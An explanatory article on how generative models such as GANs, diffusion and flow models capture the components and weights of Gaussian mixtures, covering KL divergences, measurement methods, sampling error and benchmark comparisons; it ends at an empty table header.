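# Mode coverage and mode proportions in generative models trained on mixtures of Gaussians

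## Mixtures of Gaussians and what it means to learn one

A generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into new examples of some kind of data, such as photographs, speech or molecules. It learns from a training set, and its output should follow the same probability distribution as the data. Realistic examples are not enough for this. Suppose four in five training photographs show dogs and the rest show cats. A model could produce flawless dogs and no cats, or flawless dogs and cats in equal numbers, and someone looking at the pictures one at a time would find nothing wrong. Mode coverage concerns whether every kind of example appears in the output, and mode proportions concern how often each kind appears compared with how often it should.

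Both are awkward to check on photographs, since nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. So researchers also train these models on data of their own making, for which they do have the formula, and a common choice is a mixture of Gaussians. Its density is

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

where N(x; μ_k, Σ_k) is the familiar bell curve, in as many dimensions as the data have, with its centre at the mean μ_k and its width and tilt set by the covariance Σ_k. Each of these bell curves is a component. The number π_k is the component's true weight; the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

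To draw a point from the mixture, one picks component k with probability π_k and then samples from that component's Gaussian. The true weight π_k is therefore also the expected share of the data that comes from component k. *Distribution-Conditioned Transport* (2026) builds the datasets for its experiments this way, with three components in the plane and 1,000 points from each mixture. The model is normally trained on only the pooled points, without labels for the components that produced them.

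One small mixture will serve as the running example. It lives on a line and has two components of unit variance, a large one centred at 5 and a small one centred at −5:

p(x) = 0.8 N(x; 5, 1) + 0.2 N(x; −5, 1)

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) used the same weights in two dimensions, with centres at (5, 5) and (−5, −5). The two centres on the line are ten standard deviations apart, so each component makes its own peak, or mode, in the density. (Two equal bell curves less than two standard deviations apart merge into a single peak, so a component does not always have its own mode.) Halfway between the peaks, the density is more than 200,000 times lower than at the top of the larger one, so the gap is practically empty and samples that a model puts there are errors.

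Researchers use mixtures of Gaussians because the correct answer is known. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) ran their evaluation methods on a generator of face images and found some of the results hard to interpret, because there is no known correct answer for real images. On Gaussians, they could compute the correct answer from the formula and see which methods came close to it. As an intermediate case, they fitted Gaussians to numerical summaries of the face images and sampled from those, so that the correct answer was again known.

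### Ways to get the mixture wrong

A model trained on the running example can drop the smaller component (mode dropping). All its samples then land near 5, and its generated weights, meaning the shares of its samples that belong to each component, are 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. It can also reweight the components, producing good samples near both centres but splitting them 0.5 and 0.5. A third possible failure is mode interpolation, where the model puts samples near 0, although the data have none there.

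Dropping a component is not obviously the worst of these errors, despite its reputation. The model that drops the smaller component has a fifth of its probability in the wrong place, while the model that splits evenly has three tenths in the wrong place, although it covers both components. Counting the modes present would still rank the second model higher. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) lists this failure to account for imbalance among modes as a shortcoming of such counts.

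There is also no sharp boundary between dropping modes and reweighting them. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic for generated samples, starts with a mixture of seven modes and gradually moves samples from six of them into the seventh, taking from all six at once. For most of this process every mode is still present, but six have too few samples. At the end only the seventh remains. The point at which an underweighted mode counts as missing depends on how many samples one draws, since a component with a generated weight of 0.0001 appears about once in 10,000 samples.

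Sykes and colleagues illustrate a similar set of errors with four Gaussians in 64 dimensions. The data have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, and the imitation has weights 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The imitation therefore drops the first component, gives the second too much weight and the third too little, and adds a fourth that the data do not contain. They call this last error mode invention. Interpolation is a related error, but its stray samples need not form a separate peak and may make up only a thin bridge between two real ones.

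A model can get all of this right and still get the components themselves wrong. For example, it might centre the small one at −4.5 or make the large one half as wide as it should be. Errors in a component's mean and spread are independent of errors in the weights. When the components are far apart and the model puts no probability between them, the standard measure of mismatch splits into separate terms for the two kinds of error, as the formula below shows.

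### Two directions of the KL divergence

That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric. With p for the data and q for the model, there are two versions:

forward KL: KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] dx

The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the model matches the data exactly and positive otherwise. The forward KL averages over points from the data, while the reverse KL averages over points from the model.

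If w_k is the generated weight of component k, and p_k and q_k are the data and the model inside that component, the forward KL of a well-separated mixture is approximately

KL(p‖q) ≈ Σ_k π_k log (π_k / w_k) + Σ_k π_k KL(p_k‖q_k)

The first sum contains only the weights and the second only the shapes of the components.

If the model drops the smaller component, the forward KL is very large. One data point in five comes from around −5, where the model's density is close to zero and the ratio p/q is therefore enormous. A model whose samples all come from the single Gaussian at 5 has a forward KL of about 9.5 (in natural-log units, as are all the values here). This is finite because a Gaussian has some density everywhere. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) states that the forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where the data have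 some probability. It also shows that minimising the forward KL is the same as maximum likelihood, the classical method of choosing the model under which the training data are most probable.

The reverse KL averages over the model's samples, and the model produces none near −5, so that region doesn't contribute. Around 5, the model's density is 1/0.8 times the data's, so the whole divergence is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The table compares the errors. Its last row assumes that one sample in twenty comes from a unit-variance Gaussian at 0 and that the rest follow the data distribution.

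| What the model produces | Share near 5 | Share near −5 | Share between | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller component dropped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.22 |
| Reweighted to equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| One sample in twenty between | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The forward KL is about fifty times larger for the model that drops a component than for the model that gives both components equal weight, and it is very small for the model that produces stray samples. The reverse KL is largest for the model with stray samples. It is exactly log 1.25 for both of the other models, so it can't distinguish them on this mixture.

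*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, proves a general version for components that do not overlap. If the model has to be a single component j, its reverse KL to the whole mixture is −log π_j, so the best choice is the heaviest component. The paper concludes that reverse KL never penalises the absence of the others. That is slightly too strong, since 0.22 is a penalty, though a small one. The penalty shrinks with the weight of the missing component, and leaving out one of weight 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the reverse KL.

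Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) and *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) both fit a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, which it is too simple to represent. With the reverse KL, the fitted Gaussian covers one mode and misses the other. With the forward KL, it has the mean and variance of the whole mixture, so it covers both modes but also puts samples in the gap between them. In the running example, the forward KL gives a Gaussian with a centre at 3 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. Roughly 29 per cent of its samples fall between −2 and 2, where the data have about 0.1 per cent.

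A milder form of this occurs outside toy problems. In *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data for the QCD chiral phase transition* (2026), a study of simulated particle physics, a network fitted by maximum likelihood recovered two separate modes but also put probability between them that was not in the data.

Researchers use the reverse KL mostly because the forward KL needs samples from p, which are not always available. In some problems, such as variational inference, they have a formula for p (up to a constant) but no efficient way to sample from it. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies that situation, and its minimal model is again a mixture of two Gaussians. If the model is flexible enough to match the data, an exact copy minimizes the reverse KL, just as it does the forward KL. However, the reverse KL penalizes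 a model only slightly for missing a component.

### What each kind of model learns to match

The model families that researchers test on mixtures try to match different quantities, and few minimise either KL directly. For all the families below, a perfect match would give the correct weights. Wrong weights therefore point to a shortcoming in the network, the training, the amount of data or the sampling procedure.

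A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a random input into a sample in one pass, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given point came from the data rather than from the generator. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and the generator better at fooling it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the method, showed that against the best possible discriminator the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. This is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to the halfway distribution (p + q)/2. It is at most log 2, about 0.69, and is only 0.07 for a model that drops the smaller component of the running example. Goodfellow's tutorial argues that this small penalty does not explain why GANs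 tend to lose modes, because GANs trained on a maximum-likelihood objective still tend to select a small number of modes, which suggests a defect in the training procedure.

Score-based models learn the score, ∇ log p(x), which at every point x gives the direction in which the log density rises fastest. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the true score, and sampling moves random points along the learned directions, adding a little noise at each step. In the running example, the score is almost exactly 5 − x near 5 and −5 − x near −5, so the weights 0.8 and 0.2 have almost no effect on the score near either mode.

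A diffusion model is a score-based model. Its forward process shrinks each data point and adds Gaussian noise until only noise remains. A network learns the score of the noisy data at each noise level, and sampling runs the process backwards from pure noise. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) start from what they call a puzzling behaviour, which is that these models often appear to cover every mode but may get the relative weights wrong.

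Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (Geng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method by pairing a data point x with a noise point ε and drawing the straight path (1 − t)x + tε between them, along which the velocity is ε − x. Many such paths cross at any given place, and the network learns the average of their velocities there. Sampling starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the learned velocity back to t = 0. In the running example, the average velocity at t = 1 is ε − 3, because the mean of the data is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. With equal weights it would be ε, so the proportions affect what the network has to learn here. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) treats diffusion models as one choice of path between noise and data.

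One-step generators aim to avoid the many small steps that diffusion and flow models need. The model of Geng and colleagues learns the average velocity over an interval of time instead of the velocity at an instant, so it can turn noise into a sample with one network evaluation. Other one-step methods compare the distribution of the generator's output with that of the data and push the output towards the data. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) models both distributions as Gaussian mixtures for this purpose, and warns that being able to represent several modes does not ensure the right proportions. If a generator gives equal shares to two components whose proportions in the data are 0.8 and 0.2, some of its output has to move from one component to the other, but the score differences that drive this movement can be very small when the components are far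 apart.

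## Measuring the weight of each component in generated samples

A trained model outputs points without component labels. To measure the weight of each component in its samples, one has to assign each point to a component, or divide it among several, and then average over the points. There are five common ways to do this. Their estimates agree when the components are far apart and the model generates no points between them. Otherwise, they can differ by several percentage points.

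### Assigning samples to components

Nearest-centre assignment is the simplest method. It assigns each of n generated samples to the component with the closest mean μ_k, then divides each component's count by n. In the running example, this means counting the samples on either side of 0. Only about three in ten million samples from a component land on the wrong side, so the counts are practically as accurate as those from true labels. Lin and colleagues also apply the method to real data and compare the resulting shares with those of the generated samples.

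Nearest-centre assignment gives every sample to some component, however far away it is. Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017), in *VEEGAN*, a paper on a GAN variant, added a distance limit. They count a sample as high-quality if it lies within three standard deviations of the nearest mean, and a component as captured if it is the nearest one to at least one high-quality sample. Samples outside the limit are left unassigned. Even a perfect model produces some of these, because a two-dimensional Gaussian has e^(−9/2), or 1.1 per cent, of its probability more than three standard deviations from its mean. Lin and colleagues found that 98.9 per cent of the real data on their two test mixtures fell within the limit.

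The limit has to grow with the dimension. In ten dimensions, only 47 per cent of the samples from a perfect model would lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Srivastava and colleagues raised the limit to ten standard deviations for a mixture of 700-dimensional Gaussians embedded in 1,200 dimensions. If they meant the standard deviation of a single coordinate, this is still far too strict. Samples from a 700-dimensional Gaussian typically lie about √700 ≈ 26 standard deviations from the mean, so even the true distribution would score close to zero. A safer limit is the distance within which, for example, 99 per cent of true samples fall. The squared distance, in units of the variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the dimension of the Gaussian. If a component is wider in some directions than in others, one has to divide the distance in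 each direction by the standard deviation in that direction.

One can also split a sample among the components according to its responsibilities, which are the probabilities that it came from each of them. Bayes' rule gives

r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, Σ_j)

In the running example, both components have the same density at x = 0, so the responsibilities there equal the weights, 0.8 and 0.2. At x = 0.5 the larger component has a responsibility of 0.998. Averaging r_k over the samples gives an estimate of the weight of component k. *Transport along Local Annealing Paths* (2026) relies on the underlying identity that a component's weight in a distribution equals its average responsibility over that distribution. The true weights are unknown in that paper's setting, so it trains a separate model for each component and uses responsibilities to determine each one's weight.

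The identity holds for samples from the data distribution. For samples from a model, the average of r_k is biased towards the true weights, because the formula for r_k contains them. Expectation-maximisation (EM) removes this bias. It starts from a guess w for the generated weights, computes the responsibilities with w in place of π, averages them over the samples, takes the averages as the new w, and repeats until w stops changing. The result is the set of weights that makes the generated samples most probable, with the means and covariances held at their true values. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) gives the same two steps for networks that output a Gaussian mixture, where the second step also adjusts the means and covariances.

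These methods need a formula for the mixture, or at least a list of its centres. When neither is available, researchers use a classifier. For images made by stacking three handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues used a classifier to identify the digit in each layer, which put every image into one of 1,000 classes. *Sample Weighting as an Explanation for Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Eide, Solberg and Kåsen, 2020) labels generated images with a classifier, then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's class frequencies and the dataset's. Classification errors distort the measured weights much as overlap between components does, and a classifier with no "none of these" option assigns even meaningless images to a class. The classes also have to be plausible as components. Srivastava and colleagues did not use this method on the CIFAR-10 photographs because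 each of the ten classes is too varied to count as one mode.

### Where the methods disagree

The table shows the share of samples that four of the methods assign to the first component, with enough samples that sampling error is negligible. In the overlap case, two components with unit variance have means 1 and −1. Their true weights are equal, but the model has learned 0.7 and 0.3. The unequal-width case is the running example with the standard deviation of the smaller component raised from 1 to 4, and the model matches the true distribution exactly. The last case uses the model from the previous section that puts one sample in twenty around 0.

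| Case | Correct share | Nearest centre | Within three standard deviations | Average responsibility | Weights refitted by EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.700 | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Unequal widths | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Samples between | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.788 |

When components overlap, only refitting recovers the correct weights. Nearest-centre assignment sends 16 per cent of each component's samples to the other one, which makes the generated weights look more equal than they are. The average responsibility, 0.610, is even further off because it assumes weights of 0.5 and 0.5. It is also the first EM estimate when EM starts from the true weights, and later steps raise that estimate to 0.700.

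Refitting can also give wrong weights, because it assumes the generated components have the correct means and shapes. An error in the means can therefore appear as an error in the weights. If the model in the overlap case had learned equal weights but shifted both centres to the right by 0.2, EM would estimate a weight of about 0.58 for the right-hand component.

When the components have unequal widths, nearest-centre assignment gives the wrong weights even for an exact copy of the mixture, because about a tenth of the wide component's samples fall closer to the other centre. The approach of Lin and colleagues helps by assigning real samples with the same rule. The real samples' shares then also come out as 0.821 and 0.179, so the comparison correctly shows no difference.

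Samples between components cause problems for every method that must assign each sample to a component. Only the distance limit leaves them unassigned, and it also measures their share (5 per cent in this case). For well-separated components, the best choice is probably nearest-centre assignment with a distance limit, provided the unassigned share is reported. For overlapping components, it is probably refitting with a check on the components' shapes.

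### Summary numbers

Papers rarely print the full list of weights. They usually report one or more of five numbers. The number of components covered and the percentage of high-quality samples follow from the rule of Srivastava and colleagues. The other three depend only on the generated weights:

reverse KL over components: KL(w‖π) = Σ_k w_k log (w_k / π_k)

total variation over weights: TV = ½ Σ_k |w_k − π_k|

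entropy of the weights: H(w) = −Σ_k w_k log w_k

A missing component contributes nothing to the reverse KL, by the convention 0 log 0 = 0. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) states this convention explicitly. The table gives all five numbers for models of the running example, using nearest-centre weights.

| What the model produces | Components covered | High-quality samples | Reverse KL over components | Total variation | Entropy |
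|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 2 | 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Smaller component dropped | 1 | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Shares swapped (0.2 and 0.8) | 2 | 99.7% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One sample in twenty between | 2 | 95.0% | 0.0007 | 0.015 | 0.52 |

The percentage of high-quality samples does not measure component weights. A model that reproduces one component perfectly and omits the others scores as well as an exact copy of the mixture, and it can reach 100 per cent if that component is slightly too narrow. Srivastava and colleagues report a GAN that put all its samples on one of eight Gaussians and scored 99.3 per cent. The method of Liu and colleagues scores 99.5 to 99.7 per cent on mixtures where the data themselves score 98.9 per cent, so its components are probably slightly too narrow.

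Counting components has the opposite fault. One good sample is enough for a component to count, so with 2,500 samples and 25 equal components, a component that receives 1 per cent of its proper share can pass as covered. Stray samples don't affect the count either. In the tables of Liu and colleagues, a GAN with many generators covers all 25 components and has a reverse KL of 0.047, yet only 40.7 per cent of its samples are high-quality. According to *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026), the field moved to pairs of measures, one for fidelity and one for coverage, because a single score mixes up sample quality with mode coverage.

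The reverse KL over components is less likely to give a misleadingly good score, but like the full reverse KL, it can't distinguish the dropped component from equal shares in the running example. It is also undefined when a model covers no component, as happened in two of one method's ten training runs in the benchmark of Lin and colleagues. They averaged over the other eight runs, so the two worst runs did not count against the method.

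Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its samples, regardless of the target weights, so the model with swapped shares has the same entropy as the data. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia et al., 2024), a benchmark of methods for sampling from a known density, scales entropy from 0, when all samples fall in one component, to 1, when they are spread equally over all components. This suits targets with equal weights, and the paper gives a separate criterion for other targets. In the running example, a model with equal weights would score highest, although those weights are wrong. The printed formula also averages the entropy of each sample's assignment, which is zero when the sample clearly belongs to one component. The 0-to-1 scale makes sense only if one averages the assignments before taking the entropy.

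Weights measured from samples can also differ from the weights in the model's own parameters. Chen and colleagues fit a mixture model to two Gaussians and find that ordinary training can end with one wide component covering both. The fitted model then relies on a single component, so its own weights have low entropy. But if the wide component is centred halfway between two equal Gaussians, assigning each sample to the nearest Gaussian's centre gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which have the highest possible entropy.

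Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the share of the model's samples that would have to move to a different component to correct the weights, and it equals the sum of the shortfalls of all the underweighted components. Papers do not always define it consistently. *Bridge Matching Sampler* (2026) gives the sum of absolute weight differences without the factor ½ but states a range from 0 to 1, although that sum can reach 2. Comparing values from two papers therefore requires first checking whether each includes the ½.

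The main weakness of total variation between the true and estimated weights is that it stays small when a rare component is lost. Losing a component of weight 0.01 adds only 0.01. *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) tests a mixture of two components, the heavier of which has weight 0.9. When the components are far apart, a standard Markov chain method gets stuck in the heavier one and overestimates its weight. Even if the estimate is 1, so that the lighter component is missing entirely, the total variation is only 0.1.

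Ratios of component weights are better at revealing missing or underweighted components. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) uses a test mixture with 13 equal components. It reports the total variation along with the ratio of the largest estimated weight to the smallest, and gives "NA" if a method misses a component. For unequal weights, one can use the smallest ratio of estimated to true weight, w_k/π_k. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* (2026) defines coverage this way, requiring every component to keep at least a fixed fraction of its true weight. It also distinguishes hard collapse, where a component has no probability, from soft collapse, where it stays below a chosen fraction of its true weight for some length of time. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) argued that a small overall distance between two distributions does not guarantee coverage, and instead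 proposed a lower bound on the generator's density at every point.

Metrics based on component weights don't measure the shape of each component. In the 13-component test, one of the diffusion samplers finds every component but generates a roughly symmetric, Gaussian cloud for each, even though the true components are skewed.

### What wrong weights cost in KL divergence

The previous section stated that the forward KL splits into a term for the weights and a term for the shapes. To see why, draw a region A_k around each component so that the regions do not overlap and contain nearly all the probability of both the data and the model. Inside A_k only one component matters, so p(x) ≈ π_k p_k(x) and q(x) ≈ w_k q_k(x). The logarithm of the ratio then becomes a sum,

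log [p(x) / q(x)] ≈ log (π_k / w_k) + log [p_k(x) / q_k(x)]

The first part is constant within the region. Multiplying by π_k p_k(x), integrating over A_k and adding up the regions gives

KL(p‖q) ≈ KL(π‖w) + Σ_k π_k KL(p_k‖q_k)

When the components overlap, the right-hand side is too large. By the chain rule for the KL divergence, the excess is exactly the KL divergence between the data's responsibilities and the model's, averaged over the data. When the components are well separated, both sets of responsibilities are almost always near 0 or 1 and agree, so the excess is close to zero.

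Suppose that two components have true weights 0.5 and 0.5 and a model learns them as 0.7 and 0.3, with perfect shapes. The forward KL is

0.5 log (0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log (0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

This is a large mistake by most standards, since one sample in five is in the wrong component and one component appears more than twice as often as the other. But it lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.087, about as much as moving both centres by 0.42 standard deviations. In 1,000 dimensions, making every component 1 per cent too wide along each coordinate lowers it by 0.098, more than the wrong weights do, though nobody looking at the samples would notice. A model that does well on likelihood can therefore have poor weights, so one has to measure them separately.

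### Sampling error

Even a perfect model's measured weights would contain some error, because the number of samples is finite. If n samples are independent, the measured weight of component k has a standard error of √(π_k(1 − π_k)/n). Srivastava et al. and Lin et al. both use 2,500 samples for their mixtures in the plane. With that many samples, a perfect model's measured weight in the running example would be 0.8 ± 0.008, which is precise enough for most purposes. With 25 equal components, each should receive 100 samples, with a standard error of about 10, and one of the 25 will typically be off by more than two standard errors by chance alone.

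Rare components need far more samples. Even a perfect model has a probability of 0.999^2500, or about 8 per cent, of producing no samples from a component of weight 0.001 in 2,500 draws. If the mixture had ten such components, at least one would be absent more than half the time, and a simple count would wrongly indicate mode dropping. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing a component of weight π_k at least once, one needs about 3/π_k samples, or 3,000 for a weight of 0.001. Estimating the weight takes many more samples, because a standard error of a tenth of the weight requires about 100/π_k samples, which is roughly 2,400 for a weight of 0.04 and 100,000 for a weight of 0.001.

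The summary numbers inherit this error, and it always makes a perfect model look worse. For small deviations, the reverse KL over components is approximately ½ Σ_k (w_k − π_k)²/π_k. The average value of (w_k − π_k)² for a perfect model is π_k(1 − π_k)/n, so the average KL is

½ Σ_k (1 − π_k)/n = (K − 1)/2n

where K is the number of components. With 2,500 samples this is 0.0014 for 8 components and 0.0048 for 25. Liu and colleagues report 0.0014 for their method on 8 components. If they used 2,500 samples, as the earlier papers did, and compared them with the exact weights, their score is what a perfect model would get on average, and no method could be expected to improve on it. For the 1,000 classes of stacked digits, the floor with 26,000 samples is about 0.019, so nearly a third of the 0.06 that Lin and colleagues report for their best models is sampling error.

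Sampling error also gives total variation a floor, which for K equal components is about 0.4 √((K − 1)/n), or 0.04 for 25 components and 2,500 samples. *A Trust Region Approach for Learning Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) uses the total variation over weights as a main test for mode collapse, with 4,000 samples and mixtures of 5 to 40 components whose weights differ by at most a factor of three. Its own method scores about 0.2 on all of them, and the others score 0.28 or more. Sampling error accounts for only about 0.04 even with 40 components, so most of the measured error comes from the methods themselves, and about a fifth of the best method's samples are in the wrong component.

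Repeated training adds another source of variation, because two runs of the same method can learn different weights. Srivastava and colleagues average over five runs and Lin and colleagues over ten, but averaging can hide dropped components. If one run drops the first component and another drops the second, their average weights may look fine.

### Reporting each component

*CADMA* (2026) gives separate diagnostics for components that receive too few samples and those that receive too many. It tests them on the seven-mode mixture described earlier and on sets where outliers replace the samples of some modes. Roy, Mukherjee and Patil (2026), in *Optimal Self-Distillation for Rectified Flow via Linear Probing*, report what they call mode mass error alongside the usual distance between distributions. On a mixture of four Gaussians, a correction to a badly tuned flow model lowers this error from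 about 0.087 to 0.025. Because the error is a single number, it does not show which components received too many or too few samples.

When a mixture has only a few components, it is easy to report the weight of each one. Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* for three narrow Gaussians in the plane with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. They train a small diffusion model, draw 10,000 samples, assign each to its nearest centre, and list the target and measured share of each component at several sampling temperatures. At the ordinary temperature, which should reproduce the data, the measured shares are 0.794, 0.091 and 0.115.

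The model produces the third component about a quarter more often than the second, although both have a weight of 0.1 in the data and the reported KL for this setting is only 0.001. With 10,000 samples, the standard error for a weight of 0.1 is 0.003, so the second component's weight is three standard errors too low and the third's is five too high.

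## GANs trained on eight or twenty-five Gaussians

Two mixtures in the plane have become the standard tests for mode dropping in GANs. The 2D ring has eight equally weighted components with means evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. In the version Lin and colleagues used, each component has a standard deviation of 0.01 in both directions, so neighbouring means are about 77 standard deviations apart. The 2D grid has 25 equally weighted components with means on a five-by-five square lattice with a spacing of 2. Each component has a standard deviation of 0.05, so neighbouring means are 40 standard deviations apart.

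With such wide gaps, there is little doubt about which component a good sample belongs to, but the components are also very small. The discs of three standard deviations around the eight ring means cover only 0.6 per cent of the square enclosing the ring. On a scatter plot, a generator's samples can seem to fall in the right eight places even if hardly any count as high-quality.

### The ideal solution

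The original GAN objective is

min_G max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a point from the data, z is the random input and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. For a fixed generator with density q, one can find the best discriminator separately at each point. It has to maximise p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D), and the maximum lies at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

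Substituting D* into the objective gives 2 JS(p, q) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is smallest only when q equals p, so the ideal solution is the true mixture with the true weights.

If the generated components have the right shapes, D* near component k is π_k/(π_k + w_k). On the ring it equals ½ for a component with its proper share of samples, ⅓ for a component with twice its share, and 1 for a missing component. A generator that puts everything on one ring component has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.50, not far below the maximum of 0.69. A generator that misses one component and spreads its samples evenly over the other seven has a divergence of 0.045. The ideal objective therefore penalises a complete collapse much more heavily than a single missing component.

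### Why training goes round in circles

Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator update would take far too long, so the two networks take turns making small updates. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that this can go wrong because, against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its samples on the single point where D is highest. Every generator update is therefore a partial collapse towards that point. The discriminator then lowers D there, so the maximum shifts elsewhere and the generator moves towards the new maximum.

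A mixture of two equal components, A and B, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Let w be the generated weight of A, and let c be how much more realistic the discriminator rates A than B. The generator shifts samples towards A when c is positive, and the discriminator lowers c when A has more than half of the samples:

dw/dt = a c, dc/dt = b (½ − w)

where a and b are the two learning speeds. Combining the equations gives d²w/dt² = −ab (w − ½), which is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The generated weight swings around the correct value of ½ for ever. Its average over time is right, yet the weight at the moment when training stops can be almost anything. The logistic loss of a real discriminator adds some friction, so in practice the swings may die out or continue, depending on the networks and the step sizes. Metz and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors,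 where alternating gradient steps of a fixed size do not converge.

On a ring of eight Gaussians, the generator of their plain GAN cycled from one component to the next without settling, and never had much probability on more than one at a time. The evidence is a series of heatmaps from successive stages of training, without measured weights, but the pattern is so extreme that measurements are hardly necessary.

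Their remedy, unrolling, computes K further discriminator updates before each generator update and differentiates the generator's loss through them. This adds a term to the generator's gradient for how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. If the generator starts to concentrate on one point, the simulated discriminator lowers D there and the generator's loss rises, which discourages the move. With K = 10, the generator quickly spread over all eight components and converged to the data distribution.

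Giving the discriminator K more updates is not enough to get this effect, because it leaves out the extra term. Metz and colleagues tried that on the ring and found that unrolling worked better. The extra term shrinks to zero as K grows, since small changes to a fully trained discriminator no longer affect the loss, so it matters only for the partly trained discriminators that people use in practice.

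### One method, two very different scores

VEEGAN, the GAN variant of Srivastava and colleagues, adds a reconstructor network that maps data back to the generator's random input. Training pushes the reconstructor both to map the real data to a standard Gaussian and to invert the generator. If the generator has dropped a component, the reconstructor can't easily do both. If it is trained only to invert the generator, it gets no training on points from the missing component, so it is unlikely to map the real data to a Gaussian. If it does map all the real data to a Gaussian, it will fail to recover the generator's inputs. Training penalizes either failure. The penalty for failing to recover the generator's inputs does not depend on the discriminator, so it can still guide the generator where the discriminator gives no useful signal.

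Srivastava and colleagues tested VEEGAN on the ring and the grid against a plain GAN, an unrolled GAN with five unrolling steps, and Adversarially Learned Inference (ALI), which, like VEEGAN, trains a network to map data to noise. Lin and colleagues later ran the plain GAN, ALI and their own method, PacGAN, on the same two mixtures. The table gives the number of components covered and the share of high-quality samples, averaged over five runs in the VEEGAN set-up and ten in the PacGAN set-up.

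| Method | Set-up | Ring, of 8 | High-quality | Grid, of 25 | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | VEEGAN | 1 | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| Plain GAN | PacGAN | 6.3 | 98.2% | 17.3 | 94.8% |
| ALI | VEEGAN | 2.8 | 0.13% | 15.8 | 1.6% |
| ALI | PacGAN | 6.6 | 97.6% | 24.1 | 95.7% |
| Unrolled GAN | VEEGAN | 7.6 | 35.6% | 23.6 | 16% |
| VEEGAN | VEEGAN | 8 | 52.9% | 24.6 | 40% |
| PacGAN, four samples | PacGAN | 7.8 | 95.9% | 24.8 | 93.6% |

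The plain GAN covers one ring component in one set-up and 6.3 in the other. On the grid, almost none of its samples are high-quality in the first set-up and nearly all are in the second. The method is nominally the same, but the networks differ. The VEEGAN experiments used small networks with two hidden layers and no normalisation in the discriminator. Lin and colleagues took their architecture from the code for ALI, with four hidden layers of 400 units and batch normalisation in the generator, and trained for 400 passes over 100,000 points. Srivastava and colleagues note in a footnote that a plain GAN can recover all 25 grid components with other settings. The scores therefore depend on the architecture and training schedule as well as the method, so one can compare methods only within a set-up.

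Some of the mode counts are low because nearly all the samples missed the tiny discs. Only 0.13 per cent of ALI's samples on the ring were high-quality, or about three out of 2,500. Three samples scattered at random over eight equal components would hit about 2.6 of them on average, which is close to the reported 2.8. ALI's low count there is therefore no evidence that it favoured some components over others.

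### Missing components and uneven weights

Lin and colleagues also report the reverse KL over components, which allows a rough separation of mode dropping from reweighting. With K components of equal true weight, of which a model covers m, the formula splits into two parts:

KL(w‖π) = ln(K/m) + [ln m − H(w)]

The term ln(K/m) is the score the model would get if it spread its samples evenly over the m components it covers. The bracket measures how unevenly it spreads them, and is zero when the m weights are equal. The next table applies this decomposition to the grid results and includes minibatch discrimination, an older method that gives the discriminator information about how similar the samples in a batch are.

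| Method | Components covered | Reverse KL | Due to missing components | Due to uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
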